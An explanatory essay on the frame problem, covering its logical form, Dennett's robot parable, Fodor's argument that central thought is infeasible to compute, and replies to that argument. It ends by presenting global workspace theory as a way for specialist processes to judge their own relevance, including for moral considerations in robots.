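# Global workspace theory, the frame problem, and how a machine could notice what matters morally

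## The frame problem and the problem of relevance

The frame problem began in 1969 as a technical difficulty in artificial intelligence about describing actions in formal logic. Philosophers later widened it into a general question about how a mind applies the relevant part of what it knows to a situation without first going through everything it knows. One proposed answer comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988 as an account of consciousness. On that theory, many specialized processes run in parallel and compete for access to a shared workspace with limited capacity, and the winner's information goes out to all of them.

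The problem also bears on ethics, because a machine may need to notice a moral consideration that nobody told it to look for. Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines between wards, following rules about keeping to a schedule, avoiding collisions and giving way to staff. One night its shortest route runs through a room where a family is sitting with a relative who has just died. A person would see at once that this is a reason to go another way. The robot has no rule about grief. Its sensors and the hospital's records may well supply every fact needed for that judgment, but nothing in the robot picks those facts out from thousands of others as the relevant ones.

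Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, argued that the theory explains how a mind could deal with the general form of the problem. In 2010 and 2011 the ethicist Wendell Wallach, the computer scientist Stan Franklin and the philosopher Colin Allen used a global workspace architecture to explain how an artificial agent could take account of moral considerations. The name "frame problem" covers several problems, and whether either proposal works depends on which one it has to solve.

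### The logical frame problem

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original frame problem in 1969, while they were developing the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) calls it the first formalism devoted to the subject. In this language, a situation is the state of the world at a moment, a fluent is a property that can differ from one situation to the next, and an action leads from one situation to another. McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove the banal claim that a person who looks up a friend's number in the telephone book and dials it will end up in conversation with the friend. The proof failed because their premises included the caller having a telephone at the start, but did not imply that the caller still had it after consulting the book, or that the friend was still at home. They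 had to add a hypothesis that these facts had not changed, and they saw that a longer chain of actions would need many more hypotheses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* has a smaller example, which works well with a wooden block. Two rules give the effects of two actions:

- After Paint(x, c), the colour of x is c.
- After Move(x, p), the position of x is p.

Block A is red and stands in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Common sense concludes that there is now a blue block in the garden, but the two rules yield only that the block is in the garden. Neither of them excludes the possibility that moving a block changes its colour. To get the missing conclusion, the author of the rules has to add "frame axioms", which state what each action leaves alone:

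- After Move(x, p), the colour of x is what it was before.
- After Paint(x, c), the position of x is what it was before.

With two actions and two properties there are four pairs to consider. Two of the pairs are real effects and the other two need a frame axiom. In general, for M actions and N properties, with E pairs in which the action does change the property, the number of frame axioms is

M × N − E.

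Most actions leave most things unchanged, so E is small and the total is close to M × N. Ten actions and twenty properties, with one effect per action, require 200 − 10 = 190 frame axioms. A hundred actions and a thousand properties, with three effects per action, require 99,700. Adding one more property that none of the hundred actions affects requires another hundred axioms. A shorter, general law that blue things stay blue would be false, because people can paint blue things red.

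Common sense instead assumes by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express such a default because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore built non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise (the block fell into a pot of paint on the way) can cancel an earlier conclusion. The first versions gave odd results. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott devised, someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots. A naive default allows the conclusion that the gun came unloaded during the wait and the victim lived, because that story has no more exceptions to the default than the intended one, in which the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. Better formalisms followed, and Shanahan and Baars judge that logic-based AI had "more-or-less solved" the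 logical frame problem in the 1990s.

Non-monotonic logic was only part of the solution. Raymond Reiter's influential 1991 answer stays within monotonic logic and reorganizes the axioms. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) explains that Reiter wrote one "successor state axiom" for each fluent, covering every action that could change it. For the block, the axiom is that x has colour c after an action if and only if the action was painting x in colour c, or x already had colour c and the action was not painting x in another colour. A thousand such axioms replace the 99,700. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) counts results of this kind among the major milestones of its field. However, they assume completeness, meaning that the author of the axioms has listed every way in which the property can change.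 Such a list is possible for a small world of blocks, but nobody has one for a robot in a hospital.

### Dennett's robots

The best-known illustration of the wider difficulty is a story in Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

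Its designers build a successor, R1D1, which deduces the side-effects of its plans before it acts. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off just after it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. The designers then build a third robot, R2D1, with a method for labelling implications as relevant or irrelevant. R2D1 sits outside the room and does nothing. When they shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant, and the bomb explodes again.

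R1 acts in time but on too little information. R2D1 may have labelled every implication correctly, but it examines each one before dismissing it, so the labels save no work. Dennett cites a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that explains why the deductive approach invites this failure. If a programmer adds axioms about relevance to a deductive system, the system still derives all the unwanted theorems, and it also derives statements that they are irrelevant. Dennett thinks the designers need a robot that actually ignores most of its knowledge and works with a well-chosen part of it, without examining everything to choose that part.

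Dennett argues that knowing more about the world would not be enough to solve the robots' problem. He imagines giving R1D1 perfect knowledge of probabilities. The robot believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, with probability 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. Only the last belief matters, but neither its form nor its probability distinguishes it as relevant. Dennett concludes that the frame problem is different from the old problem of induction (how experience justifies beliefs about the future), since it would remain even if someone had solved induction.

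People face the same demand and usually meet it without noticing. To make a turkey sandwich at midnight, Dennett relies on many facts, such as that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives. He doesn't recite these facts to himself, but he must somehow be using them, because he would have changed his plan if he had heard that the turkey was poisoned or the plate dirty. He therefore thinks that AI researchers had found "a new, deep epistemological problem" for everyone who wants to explain thinking, rather than a fault in their own programs.

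Dennett also considers a workaround from Minsky and Roger Schank, who proposed giving programs stereotypes of common situations, such as a visit to a restaurant. Such a program attends to whatever its stereotype includes and assumes that the rest is normal. It does well as long as events follow the stereotype or variations that the designer foresaw. When they don't, it tends to go on doing something useless, and the designer has to add a provision for the new case by hand. The medicine robot is in much the same position, since it relies on a set of rules and none of them covers a death in the family.

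### Fodor's version

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the problem its most ambitious form. He began, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), with a contrast between perception and thought that centred on informational encapsulation. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) compares an encapsulated system, or module, to a special-purpose computer that can consult only its own database and the current input. His simplest illustration is the blink reflex. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, however certain you are that this friend would never hurt you, because the reflex has no access to that belief. Vision involves far more computation than a reflex, but it is isolated in the same way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to people who have measured them.

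Encapsulation makes a system faster but less accurate. A system with a small private database hardly has to choose what to consult. Fodor held that higher processes, such as forming beliefs and solving problems, are instead informationally unencapsulated, meaning that no limit is set in advance on the information they may need. He likened them to scientific discovery and attributed to them two properties that are easy to confuse.

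The first is isotropy, meaning that any belief may turn out to bear on any other. Suppose someone wants to know whether the local pharmacy will have a certain drug tomorrow. If they know that the drug arrives through a foreign port, a strike at that port may matter more than anything about the pharmacy itself. No one could have drawn a boundary around "facts about the pharmacy" beforehand and been sure of including the strike.

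Fodor called the second property Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A belief's Quinean properties depend on the whole set of beliefs it belongs to. Simplicity is an example. Suppose two detectives consider the hypothesis that the gardener committed a burglary. One already believes that the gardener had a key and large debts, so she needs to assume little else. The other believes neither and would have to suppose a stolen key and a hidden motive. The hypothesis is simple only given the first detective's beliefs.

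A mechanism that could retrieve one decisive fact from anywhere in memory would do much to handle isotropy, but that ability alone would not let it measure how well a hypothesis fits everything else the thinker believes. A mechanism can therefore answer one half of Fodor's challenge without answering the other. A global workspace is meant to make information from any source available to every process, so it appears to answer the isotropy half.

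In 1987 Fodor summed up the frame problem as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", seen from an engineer's point of view. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call his version the "loosest and grandest reinterpretation of all". It is indeed loose, since it no longer has anything special to do with actions and their effects and arises for any unencapsulated process. Fodor went on to argue that such processes are not feasible as computations, a claim that Shanahan and Baars set out to rebut.

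### Finding what is relevant, and what makes it relevant

These writings raise two questions, and a good answer to one may not answer the other. The computational question is how a system can find the relevant information in time. The epistemological question is what makes the information relevant. Answering the second would provide a standard of relevance, meaning whatever makes it correct, and not merely usual, to count a piece of information as relevant.

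The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard shows that a program can solve the problem of speed without solving the problem of relevance. After each movement, the robot must update its stored facts. Checking every fact would take too long, so most symbolic AI programs use what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, revising only the facts that the action directly concerns. The robot updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. This is fast enough, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and the robot's record of it is now false. The strategy includes no way to identify which facts the robot should have checked.

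The designer also cannot simply attach the right facts to each action, because relevance varies with the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the patch of shelf under the cup is now exposed. The designer could write a rule for each context, but the robot would then have to recognize its context, which it can do only by picking out the relevant features of its surroundings. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, saw an infinite regress here. A defender of rules can reply that the regress stops at simple cues that trigger a response without further judgment. That reply is plausible for a kitchen, but it leaves open why those cues should be the right ones and how well they would work in a setting for which nobody chose them.

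A search engine takes only a fraction of a second to find every page in its index that contains both "banana" and "mandolin", so a very large store of information doesn't prevent fast retrieval. But, as the Encyclopedia points out, someone has to supply the two words. It remains unexplained how a thinker could work out that bananas and mandolins are relevant to the problem at hand.

Fodor illustrated the epistemological question with the "fridgeon", which he defined as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Turning off the refrigerator then changes a property of every particle in the universe, which violates the common-sense default that most actions leave most things unchanged. A logician can describe this change in one line, so it causes no trouble for the logical frame problem. But it shows that the default works only for someone who already knows to count colour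 as a property but not being a fridgeon, and the default itself provides no way to decide which properties to count.

These difficulties can also arise for machines that don't store their knowledge as sentences. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem without mentioning sentences, as the problem of explaining how "non-magical systems" think and act in ways that are sensitive to what is relevant in context. Shanahan and Baars also accept an argument that the problem can arise for connectionist theories, which model the mind as a network of simple units.

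### Six problems with one name

The philosopher Sheldon Chow has sorted the literature into six guises of the frame problem. The teacup can illustrate all of them.

| Guise | The question | In the case of the teacup |
|---|---|---|
| AI frame problem | How can a program represent briefly that most actions leave most properties unchanged? | Stating that lifting the cup does not alter the colour of the teapot |
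| Update problem | Which beliefs must a system revise when something changes? | Revising the location of the cup, and of the spoon inside it |
| Generalized relevance problem | Of all the information that could bear on a task, what is relevant? | Telling whether the spoon, the shelf or today's date matters |
| Computational relevance problem | How does a system keep the amount it considers manageable? | Not checking every stored fact whenever the arm moves |
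| Epistemological relevance problem | How does a system consider mostly what is relevant, or know what is? | Seeing that the shelf matters for cleaning and not for tea |
| Representational relevance problem | How must a system organize its knowledge so that the right part is at hand? | Storing the spoon's location so that it follows the cup's |

Many disputes in this literature are between people discussing different rows. Dennett says the frame problem is far from solved, while the logicians say they have more or less solved it. These claims are compatible because the logicians mean the first row. Several philosophers have answered Fodor by pointing to heuristics, rules of thumb that search a little and then stop. Chow grants that heuristics can deal with the fourth row but objects that they do not address the fifth. For example, a rule to consider only the top three items on one's grocery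 list would keep the computation small, but those items might be irrelevant. When a program with heuristics succeeds, its programmers have usually decided beforehand what was relevant to its task.

Chow argues that people do not solve the epistemological relevance problem and do not need to. They get by because their knowledge is well organized, much as a reader finds a particular detective novel sooner when the shelves are ordered by author. But the argument changes the standard of success. Chow first describes the problem as one of considering mostly what is relevant, then argues that people do not solve it, since they can never be sure of having missed nothing. The second standard is far stricter, and people often meet the first. Chow accepts that their success cannot be chance and suggests that the organization of knowledge reflects the organization of the world, but leaves the explanation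 for another occasion. This account therefore leaves the epistemological question open, even if we drop the demand for a guarantee.

Both questions arise again in machine ethics, a field that took shape from about 2000 around the project of building artificial moral agents, which are machines designed to take moral considerations into account when they select actions. Much of the early work looked for a moral theory or a set of duties that a programmer could turn into rules. This approach requires someone to say in advance which features of a situation count morally, and it leaves both questions open. The hospital robot has to find the information about the family's grief in time for it to affect the choice of route, before the robot opens the door. Something must also make it correct to treat their grief as a reason to turn back, rather than the room's temperature or the number of chairs,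 which are in the same records.

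## The claim that searching all one's beliefs is infeasible

Fodor used the relevance problem to argue that the most interesting part of the mind probably does not work by computation. This was an odd position for him, since he was a founder of the computational theory of mind. On that theory, thinking is a series of steps that transform sentence-like representations according to their form, much as a proof in logic does. Fodor thought the theory suited modules, such as those that handle early vision or work out the grammar of a sentence. He doubted that it would explain central thought, by which he meant the processes that settle what to believe and what to do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

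1. Central thought is informationally unencapsulated, so any belief may bear on any question.
2. A computation with that property has to search everything the thinker believes.
3. No thinker could finish such a search in the time available.
4. People do finish their central thinking in the time available, and mostly do it well.
5. So central thought is probably not computation.

*Holism Without Tears* points out that Fodor and Dreyfus share the worry behind the first premise, although they are otherwise far apart.

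Fodor illustrates the search with someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella. In a passage from 2000 that Shanahan and Baars quote, he objected that this person's entire set of beliefs is "vastly too large a space to have to search", for this question or any other. According to Chow (2013), Fodor thought the search must cover everything because consulting all of a thinker's beliefs was the "only guaranteed way" to compute a Quinean property such as simplicity.

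In 2003 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that a processor that had to access all of a person's background beliefs, or even a large part of them, would face "an unmanageable combinatorial explosion". He accepted Fodor's diagnosis but was more hopeful, and proposed a mechanism for avoiding the explosion. His complaint differs slightly from Fodor's, which is that the list of beliefs is very long. A combinatorial explosion happens when a process has to consider combinations of the items on a list, and even a short list can have too many combinations. Thirty beliefs, for instance, form more than a billion subsets (2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824).

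### How long a search takes

Shanahan and Baars answer with the theory of computational complexity, which studies how the work in a task grows with the size of the task. Let n be the size of the input and T(n) an upper limit on the number of steps an algorithm needs for any input of that size. Their example is

T(n) = 5n² + 3n + 7.

Suppose a task with input of size n takes T(n) = 5n² + 3n + 7 steps. For n = 1,000 that is 5,003,007 steps, nearly all from the first term, so computer scientists ignore the rest and call the task "order n²". A task is tractable if T(n) grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and the class of tractable problems is called P. A task whose steps grow like 2ⁿ is intractable. Doubling n from 30 to 60 multiplies n² by four and 2ⁿ by about a billion.

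They then ask which known obstacle Fodor could have in mind. One candidate is undecidability. If thinking is proof in a logic, the logic must be able to express relations such as "John loves Mary", so it must be at least first-order, and no procedure can determine for every formula of first-order logic whether it is provable. But undecidability cannot be what sets central thought apart, because a module that reasons in first-order logic faces the same limit, however small its database, and Fodor has no such complaint about modules.

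The remaining objection is that there are too many beliefs to search. Shanahan and Baars point out that this concerns the size of n, whereas tractability concerns how fast T(n) grows. A large n does little harm if T(n) grows slowly, and for some kinds of search it grows very slowly. For example, a program can keep its items in order in a balanced binary tree. To find one, it compares the target with the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. This takes about log₂ n comparisons, or about 30 for a billion items (log₂ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 29.9). The times below assume a slow machine that makes a thousand comparisons a second.

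| Items stored | Checking every item in turn | Searching the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 1 second | 10 comparisons, 0.01 seconds |
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 20 comparisons, 0.02 seconds |
| 1 billion | 12 days | 30 comparisons, 0.03 seconds |
| 1 trillion | 32 years | 40 comparisons, 0.04 seconds |

They add that complexity results usually describe the worst case. Many instances of a problem with a bad worst case can be solved in reasonable time, even for large n. AI researchers routinely work with such problems by using heuristics, limiting the resources a computation may use, or writing "anytime" algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever they are interrupted and improve it if they have more time. An anytime algorithm offers a modest answer to Fodor's question of when to stop thinking, because the program can act on its best result so far when time runs out.

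Shanahan and Baars wrongly describe NP as the class of problems for which the best known algorithms take about 2ⁿ steps, and they call every problem in it intractable. NP contains every problem for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time (within some fixed power of n). That includes all of P, and so easy problems such as looking up a name in a sorted list. The hard problems are the NP-complete ones, into which a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in NP. Shanahan and Baars also reverse the usual test for showing that a task is this hard, which is to translate a known hard problem into the task. These mistakes don't harm their argument, because it depends on the difference between the size of n and the growth of T(n), and on how much computation a lookup takes, and they are right about both.

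The reply succeeds against Fodor's own words, since a store can be enormous and still quick to search. It is less helpful as an account of thinking. A tree works because the items have an order and the program knows what it is looking for. The person with the umbrella would need beliefs sorted by their bearing on umbrellas, and sorted again for every other question. Shanahan and Baars use the tree only to show that "infeasible" doesn't follow from "very many". They don't suggest that anyone has beliefs indexed this way, and they say that the brain plainly does not use ordered binary trees.

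In *Global Abductive Inference and Authoritative Sources*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2002) looked for a kind of search closer to what Fodor had asked about. He drew on Jon Kleinberg's procedure for searching the web, which uses the pattern of links between pages to identify authoritative ones. Clark argued that a brain could use the connections among its bodies of knowledge in a similar way, to find the ones most likely to be relevant to a given input quickly and with little computation. This improves on the alphabetical tree because connections between items can reflect their bearing on one another. On the web, however, people made the links, often because they had already judged that one page bore on another. A mind would have to build its links from experience, and it might not yet have one between the local pharmacy and a strike at a foreign port.

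### Beliefs that a thinker has to infer

This assumes that the relevant belief is already stored, but Shanahan and Baars themselves point out that it may not be. They distinguish explicit beliefs, which are "near the surface" and easy to reach, from implicit ones, which follow from the explicit beliefs but which the thinker may never have worked out.

Suppose a woman plans to visit her bank on Monday. She believes that the banks in her town close on the feast of its patron saint, that the patron is Saint George, that his feast falls on 23 April, and that Monday is 23 April. Together these beliefs imply that the bank will be shut, but that conclusion is not stored in her memory, and her belief that Saint George is the patron has no obvious connection with her errand.

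She could get there by following a chain from the banks to the patron, from the patron to his feast day, and from that date to Monday. With a good index, each link takes only about 30 comparisons, but the number of chains grows quickly. If every belief leads to a hundred others, there are 100 chains of one link, 10,000 of two, a million of three (the length she needs) and 10²⁰ of ten. So a process that explores inferences blindly does face the explosion Carruthers describes, and an index doesn't prevent it.

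Shanahan and Baars reply that nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe, and that people often miss important consequences. They don't rest their case on this, because the relevance problem is about how people ever succeed in finding what is relevant. Their main answer is that how people select relevant information from a large mass of candidate beliefs is a separate issue from how far a process can follow the consequences of those beliefs. They call the second issue "orthogonal" to the first, so it cannot support the claim that unencapsulated thought in particular is infeasible.

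This answer is partly right. Even a module with only four sentences in its database has to stop deriving consequences somewhere, so the difficulty is not unique to central thought. But if inference is separate from the search for stored beliefs, a fast search method doesn't solve the problem of inference. Dennett's first robot failed because it didn't make an inference, and finding stored beliefs faster would not have saved it.

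Peter Hankins, who discussed the paper in 2010 on the blog Conscious Entities, thinks that Shanahan and Baars underrate the task because the set of sentences to sort through is infinite, not just very large. He illustrates this by adapting one of the silly deductions from Dennett's story. The wagon's wheels will turn fewer times than there are walls in the room, fewer times than the number of walls plus one, fewer than the number plus two, and so on forever. Anyone can see that these truths are uninteresting, but Hankins asks what algorithm would let a machine recognize this.

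His objection rules out one way of extending the complexity reply, which is to derive all the implicit beliefs in advance and index them with the rest. The number of search steps, log₂ n, has no upper limit if n has none. But the objection doesn't save Fodor's argument. Even a single belief has infinitely many logical consequences, so modules also have infinitely many to ignore, and Fodor thinks modules compute perfectly well. A program also doesn't have to list an infinite set to deal with it. An addition program can handle infinitely many possible sums because it works out only the one someone enters. The hard part is explaining how a thinker finds the right consequence to work out when nobody has asked for it.

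Hankins also doubts, more fundamentally, whether any set of propositions could capture the real world. If he is right, it was a mistake to picture thought as a search through sentences, and this would count equally against Fodor's way of stating the difficulty and the reply to it.

### The same problem in a chess program

In *The Central System as a Computational Engine*, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that central thought could be computation even if searching all one's beliefs is infeasible. Her counterexample is a chess program. To choose well, the program has to project the results of each possible move as far into the game as it can. A middle-game position typically allows about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, gives 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, lines of play. Looking twelve moves ahead gives more than 10¹⁸. The program cannot examine every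 line to the end of the game, so its designers give it heuristics for picking the promising ones. Schneider says this is the relevance problem as Fodor describes it. Since a chess program is plainly computational, facing the problem doesn't show that a system isn't.

Schneider uses the same program to answer the worry about simplicity. Suppose it stores two opening plans, one that brings out a bishop early and one that brings out a rook, and has to choose the simpler one after its opponent moves a pawn. How much the pawn's move complicates a plan depends on the rest of the plan, so simplicity here is a property of the whole plan. The program can still compute it from the symbols in the plan together with its rules. Similarly, in logic, whether adding a premise produces a contradiction depends on the rest of the argument.

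Schneider thinks the worry about simplicity would be an objection in principle if it were sound, whereas the relevance problem is an empirical puzzle about how a system can determine relevance quickly enough. She thinks philosophers who confuse the two are liable to give up on research too early.

The chess example refutes the inference, but chess is a poor model of central thought. The rules and the state of the game determine in advance everything that can matter to the choice of move, so nothing from another domain can bear on it. The program's difficulty is depth, like that of the woman with her bank. Fodor could accept the example and ask for a program that finds what it needs across domains. But he would then be asking for a demonstration, and would have given up the claim that the problem itself is evidence against computation.

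Some philosophers and psychologists have tried to avoid Fodor's conclusion by dividing central thought into modules too. Schneider doubts that this would help, because encapsulation limits the search less than they suppose. She notes that face recognition, though specialized and encapsulated, still has to sift an astronomically large number of representations in real time.

### Access to everything without a search of everything

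Another reply is that an unencapsulated computation doesn't have to search every belief. It may be able to draw on any belief while consulting only a few on each occasion, just as a library card gives a reader access to a million books without requiring the reader to open them all. The philosopher Richard Samuels has defended this view. According to Chow, Samuels holds that a tractable process needs only some limit on how much information it uses, and that heuristics can provide one if they often, though not always, pick out a good part of what is relevant. To Fodor's point that exhaustive search is the only guaranteed way, Samuels replies that guarantees are irrelevant. People presumably misjudge simplicity when the judgment would have to take in too many of their beliefs, as a computational account would predict.

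Samuels (2010) considered the frame problem together with isotropy and Quinean properties, the two features of reasoning that Fodor had stressed. According to Sprevak's summary in *Computation and cognitive science* (2010), Samuels found that none of these decisively counts against a classical computational account, on which thought is the manipulation of symbols by rules, and that rival accounts deal with them no better. Samuels's alternative explanation for why cognitive science had done well with perception and badly with reasoning is that perception and the control of movement are much easier to test. If he is right, the lack of a good model of central thought is weak evidence against computation, because researchers would have struggled to find one whatever the mind's architecture.

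Fodor also argued that heuristics lead to a regress, much like the one Dreyfus saw in recognizing contexts, because anything may bear on the choice of a heuristic. Chow replies that simple cues may trigger the heuristic, or that it may be part of the mind's basic design, so that no one chooses it. Chow therefore grants that heuristics solve the infeasibility problem.

Chow is much less satisfied with the details that defenders of heuristics have offered. Carruthers relied on the "fast and frugal" heuristics of the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, which work best for narrow tasks, such as judging which of two unfamiliar cities is larger. Samuels named no particular heuristics and pointed instead to web search engines, which need someone else to supply the search words. Both also said that the mind "satisfices", or settles for a result that is good enough. Chow objects that this doesn't explain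 how the mind sets that standard or recognizes that it has met it.

Samuels (2018), in *Classical Computational Models*, calls it implausible that people survey all their beliefs, since they have neither the time nor the computing power, and says they must use some more feasible process. He considers the lack of an explanation of that process a genuine concern for classical modelling, unlike several better-known philosophical objections. *Philosophical Issues in Computational Cognitive Sciences* (2023), a handbook chapter, still lists central reasoning among the main targets of "no go" arguments, which are meant to show that computation cannot explain some part of the mind.

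Fodor's argument does not establish a conclusion that strong, but he can still fairly ask for a mechanism. Efficient lookup, chess heuristics and the bare idea of satisficing do not show how a mind finds the right information in an open-ended world. Shanahan and Baars agree that a mechanism is needed. They call unencapsulated thought "a problem rather than a mystery" and grant that they still have to explain how a brain could do it. They also think people usually pose the question badly, by assuming that a reasoning process must itself select the information it needs. They ask instead how that information becomes available to the process.

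## The global workspace, where specialists judge their own relevance

Their answer is an architecture that Baars had proposed in 1988 for a different purpose, to explain what consciousness does in a brain that works mostly unconsciously. A person is conscious of very little at any moment. Someone following one conversation at a party misses most of what the people behind them are saying. Yet a single word they do hear can bring back a memory, frighten them or change their plans for the evening. In *Global workspace dynamics*, Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013) say that one of the theory's driving questions is how consciousness can have such a small capacity and such wide effects.

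### The cycle of competition and broadcast

On Baars's theory, the brain repeats a cycle:

1. A great many specialist processes run in parallel, outside consciousness. Each does a narrow job, such as recognizing faces, understanding speech or planning a movement.
2. Specialists with something to offer compete for the global workspace, and some of them join forces.
3. One specialist or group wins. The workspace holds only a little at a time, and its contents have to be consistent with one another.
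4. The workspace broadcasts the winning information to every specialist at once.
5. Many specialists have no use for it. Others respond with a memory, an inference or an action, and their responses may enter the next competition.

Suppose a man is reading in bed when a faint smell of smoke reaches him. The specialist that detects smells makes a strong bid and wins, so the man becomes aware of the smell. After the broadcast, one specialist retrieves the memory of a candle burning downstairs, another prepares his legs to get up, and another finds the words to wake his wife. A specialist for mental arithmetic receives the same broadcast and contributes nothing. The specialists all work at the same time, but the man is aware only of what the winners broadcast, one thing after another, as a train of thought.

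A broadcast goes to every specialist, which looks wasteful. Baars and colleagues compare it to a fire alarm, which has to reach the whole community because nobody can know beforehand exactly who will need to respond. Broadcasts interfere with each other, so only one can occur at a time. Baars and colleagues estimate that each lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds, which allows five to ten a second. They suggest that capacity may be this small because each broadcast reaches the whole brain, but they admit that nobody has satisfactorily explained the limit.

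In *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, Baars (2005) compares the mind to a theatre. Working memory is the stage, attention is a spotlight, and a person is conscious only of what it lights. The specialists are the audience, sitting in the dark. Other unconscious processes, which Baars calls contexts, shape what appears on the stage. For example, passengers on a plane landing at night see the cabin tilt, although nothing in view has changed, because unconscious signals from their organs of balance affect what they see. The metaphor could mislead because the specialists also supply the actors, while a theatre audience mostly watches.

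### Pandemonium and the blackboard

The architecture is older than its use in psychology. In *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, Shanahan names two antecedents from artificial intelligence, the pandemonium and the blackboard.

In 1959, Oliver Selfridge described pandemonium, a way for a machine to recognize patterns using simple processes he called demons. Some demons look for a single feature of a letter, such as an upright stroke or a crossbar. Above them is a demon for each letter, which "shouts" louder the more of its letter's features are present. When the input is an H, the demon for H shouts loudest, and the demon for A shouts less loudly because A also has a crossbar but shares fewer features with the input. A decision demon then picks the loudest. Pandemonium already had parallel specialists that scored their own fit to the input, but the machine did not send the decision back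 to the other demons.

The blackboard lets the specialists build on each other's results. Allen Newell introduced the metaphor in 1962, and it inspired a family of AI systems that had become common by the 1980s. In the metaphor, a group of experts gathers around a blackboard, and each expert reads what is there and adds something whenever they can. In a program for understanding speech, one process might write that a stretch of sound is either "ship" or "chip". Another process that has read "computer" earlier in the sentence can then favour "chip". According to Baars, the group can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone.

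Baars connected this design with consciousness, which Newell and his colleagues had not done, as he notes in *The conscious access hypothesis* (2002). He also emphasized the workspace's limited capacity. *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), a university course's collection of passages from his book, includes a second comparison, with a television station. It fits the limit better than an ordinary blackboard, which can hold many notes at once, because a station sends one programme at a time to everyone.

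### Who decides what is relevant

Shanahan and Baars think Fodor and Carruthers tacitly assumed a different arrangement, in which a single central process does the thinking and has to select what to request from perception and memory, which stay passive until it queries them. Dennett's robots have the same design, which Shanahan and Baars call absurd.

They illustrate the alternative with an inkblot like those in the Rorschach test. To see an elephant in it, a central process would have to ask whether it is a face, then whether it is a butterfly, and continue down a list until it reached elephants. In a workspace architecture, a specialist constantly checks for elephant shapes. It does nothing noticeable until a blot resembles an elephant, and then it makes a strong bid. If it wins, the idea of an elephant goes out to all the other specialists, and no process has had to think of asking about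 elephants.

This transfer of responsibility is the central idea of their paper. A specialist only has to measure how well the current situation fits the one kind of thing it handles. It needs no information about the whole mind's goals or what the other specialists contain. Shanahan later described the key insight as allowing the responsibility for relevance "to be devolved to the parallel processes".

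Words like "announce" and "urgency" can make a specialist sound like a small person who understands the situation. Shanahan and Baars add a footnote to say that these words are only a matter of style and that a programmer could build such a system in various ways. In the version they describe, each process gives a number to its own relevance in the situation, and a central mechanism admits the process with the highest number. In symbols, let w be the latest broadcast, sᵢ the information that specialist i has of its own, and bᵢ its bid. The next contents of the workspace come from the specialist with the largest value of

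bᵢ(w, sᵢ).

Each bid depends on only part of what the system knows. The central mechanism only compares numbers, so it doesn't have to understand what they represent.

Judging relevance in parallel is much faster than judging it one item at a time. Suppose there are a million specialists, and that scoring one item or comparing two numbers takes a thousandth of a second. A robot like R2D1, which judges items one after another, needs about 17 minutes to score a million. The specialists, working in parallel, need a thousandth of a second. A knockout tournament can then find the highest bid, with half the remaining bids dropping out in each round. That takes 20 rounds (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so the whole procedure takes about 0.021 seconds.

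The architecture spreads the work over a million processors but doesn't reduce it. Together, the specialists make as many judgments as R2D1 would, and they make them again after every broadcast. Shanahan and Baars concede that a dedicated process for elephants may seem to take specialization too far. They reply that a brain with 100 billion neurons and many trillions of synapses has room for parallel processing on an enormous scale and would not need a separate neuron for each concept.

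They also list some practical advantages. If one specialist fails, the others keep working, and a designer (or evolution) can add a new specialist without changing the existing ones. The makers of the medicine robot could add a specialist that reacts to signs of mourning and leave the route planner as it was, but they would first have to realize that the robot might encounter mourning.

### Dennett's robot with five specialists

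A workspace might help Dennett's robot, though Shanahan and Baars don't redesign it themselves. The specialists and bids below are invented for illustration. The robot is in the room with the wagon, which has both the battery and the bomb on it. Each specialist makes a bid between 0 and 1.

| Specialist | What it responds to | Opening bid | Bid after the first broadcast | Bid after the second broadcast |
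|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Ways to move a wanted object | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Support | What rests on what | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Danger | Threats to the robot | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Colour | Changes of colour | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Counting | Numbers of things and events | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Transport starts with the highest bid because pulling out the wagon would bring out the battery too. Danger has information that a bomb is in the room, but not that it is on the wagon. Because the robot is about to leave, Danger bids only 0.40. Support has information that the bomb is on the wagon, but it bids 0.10 because it doesn't represent threats and nothing is moving yet.

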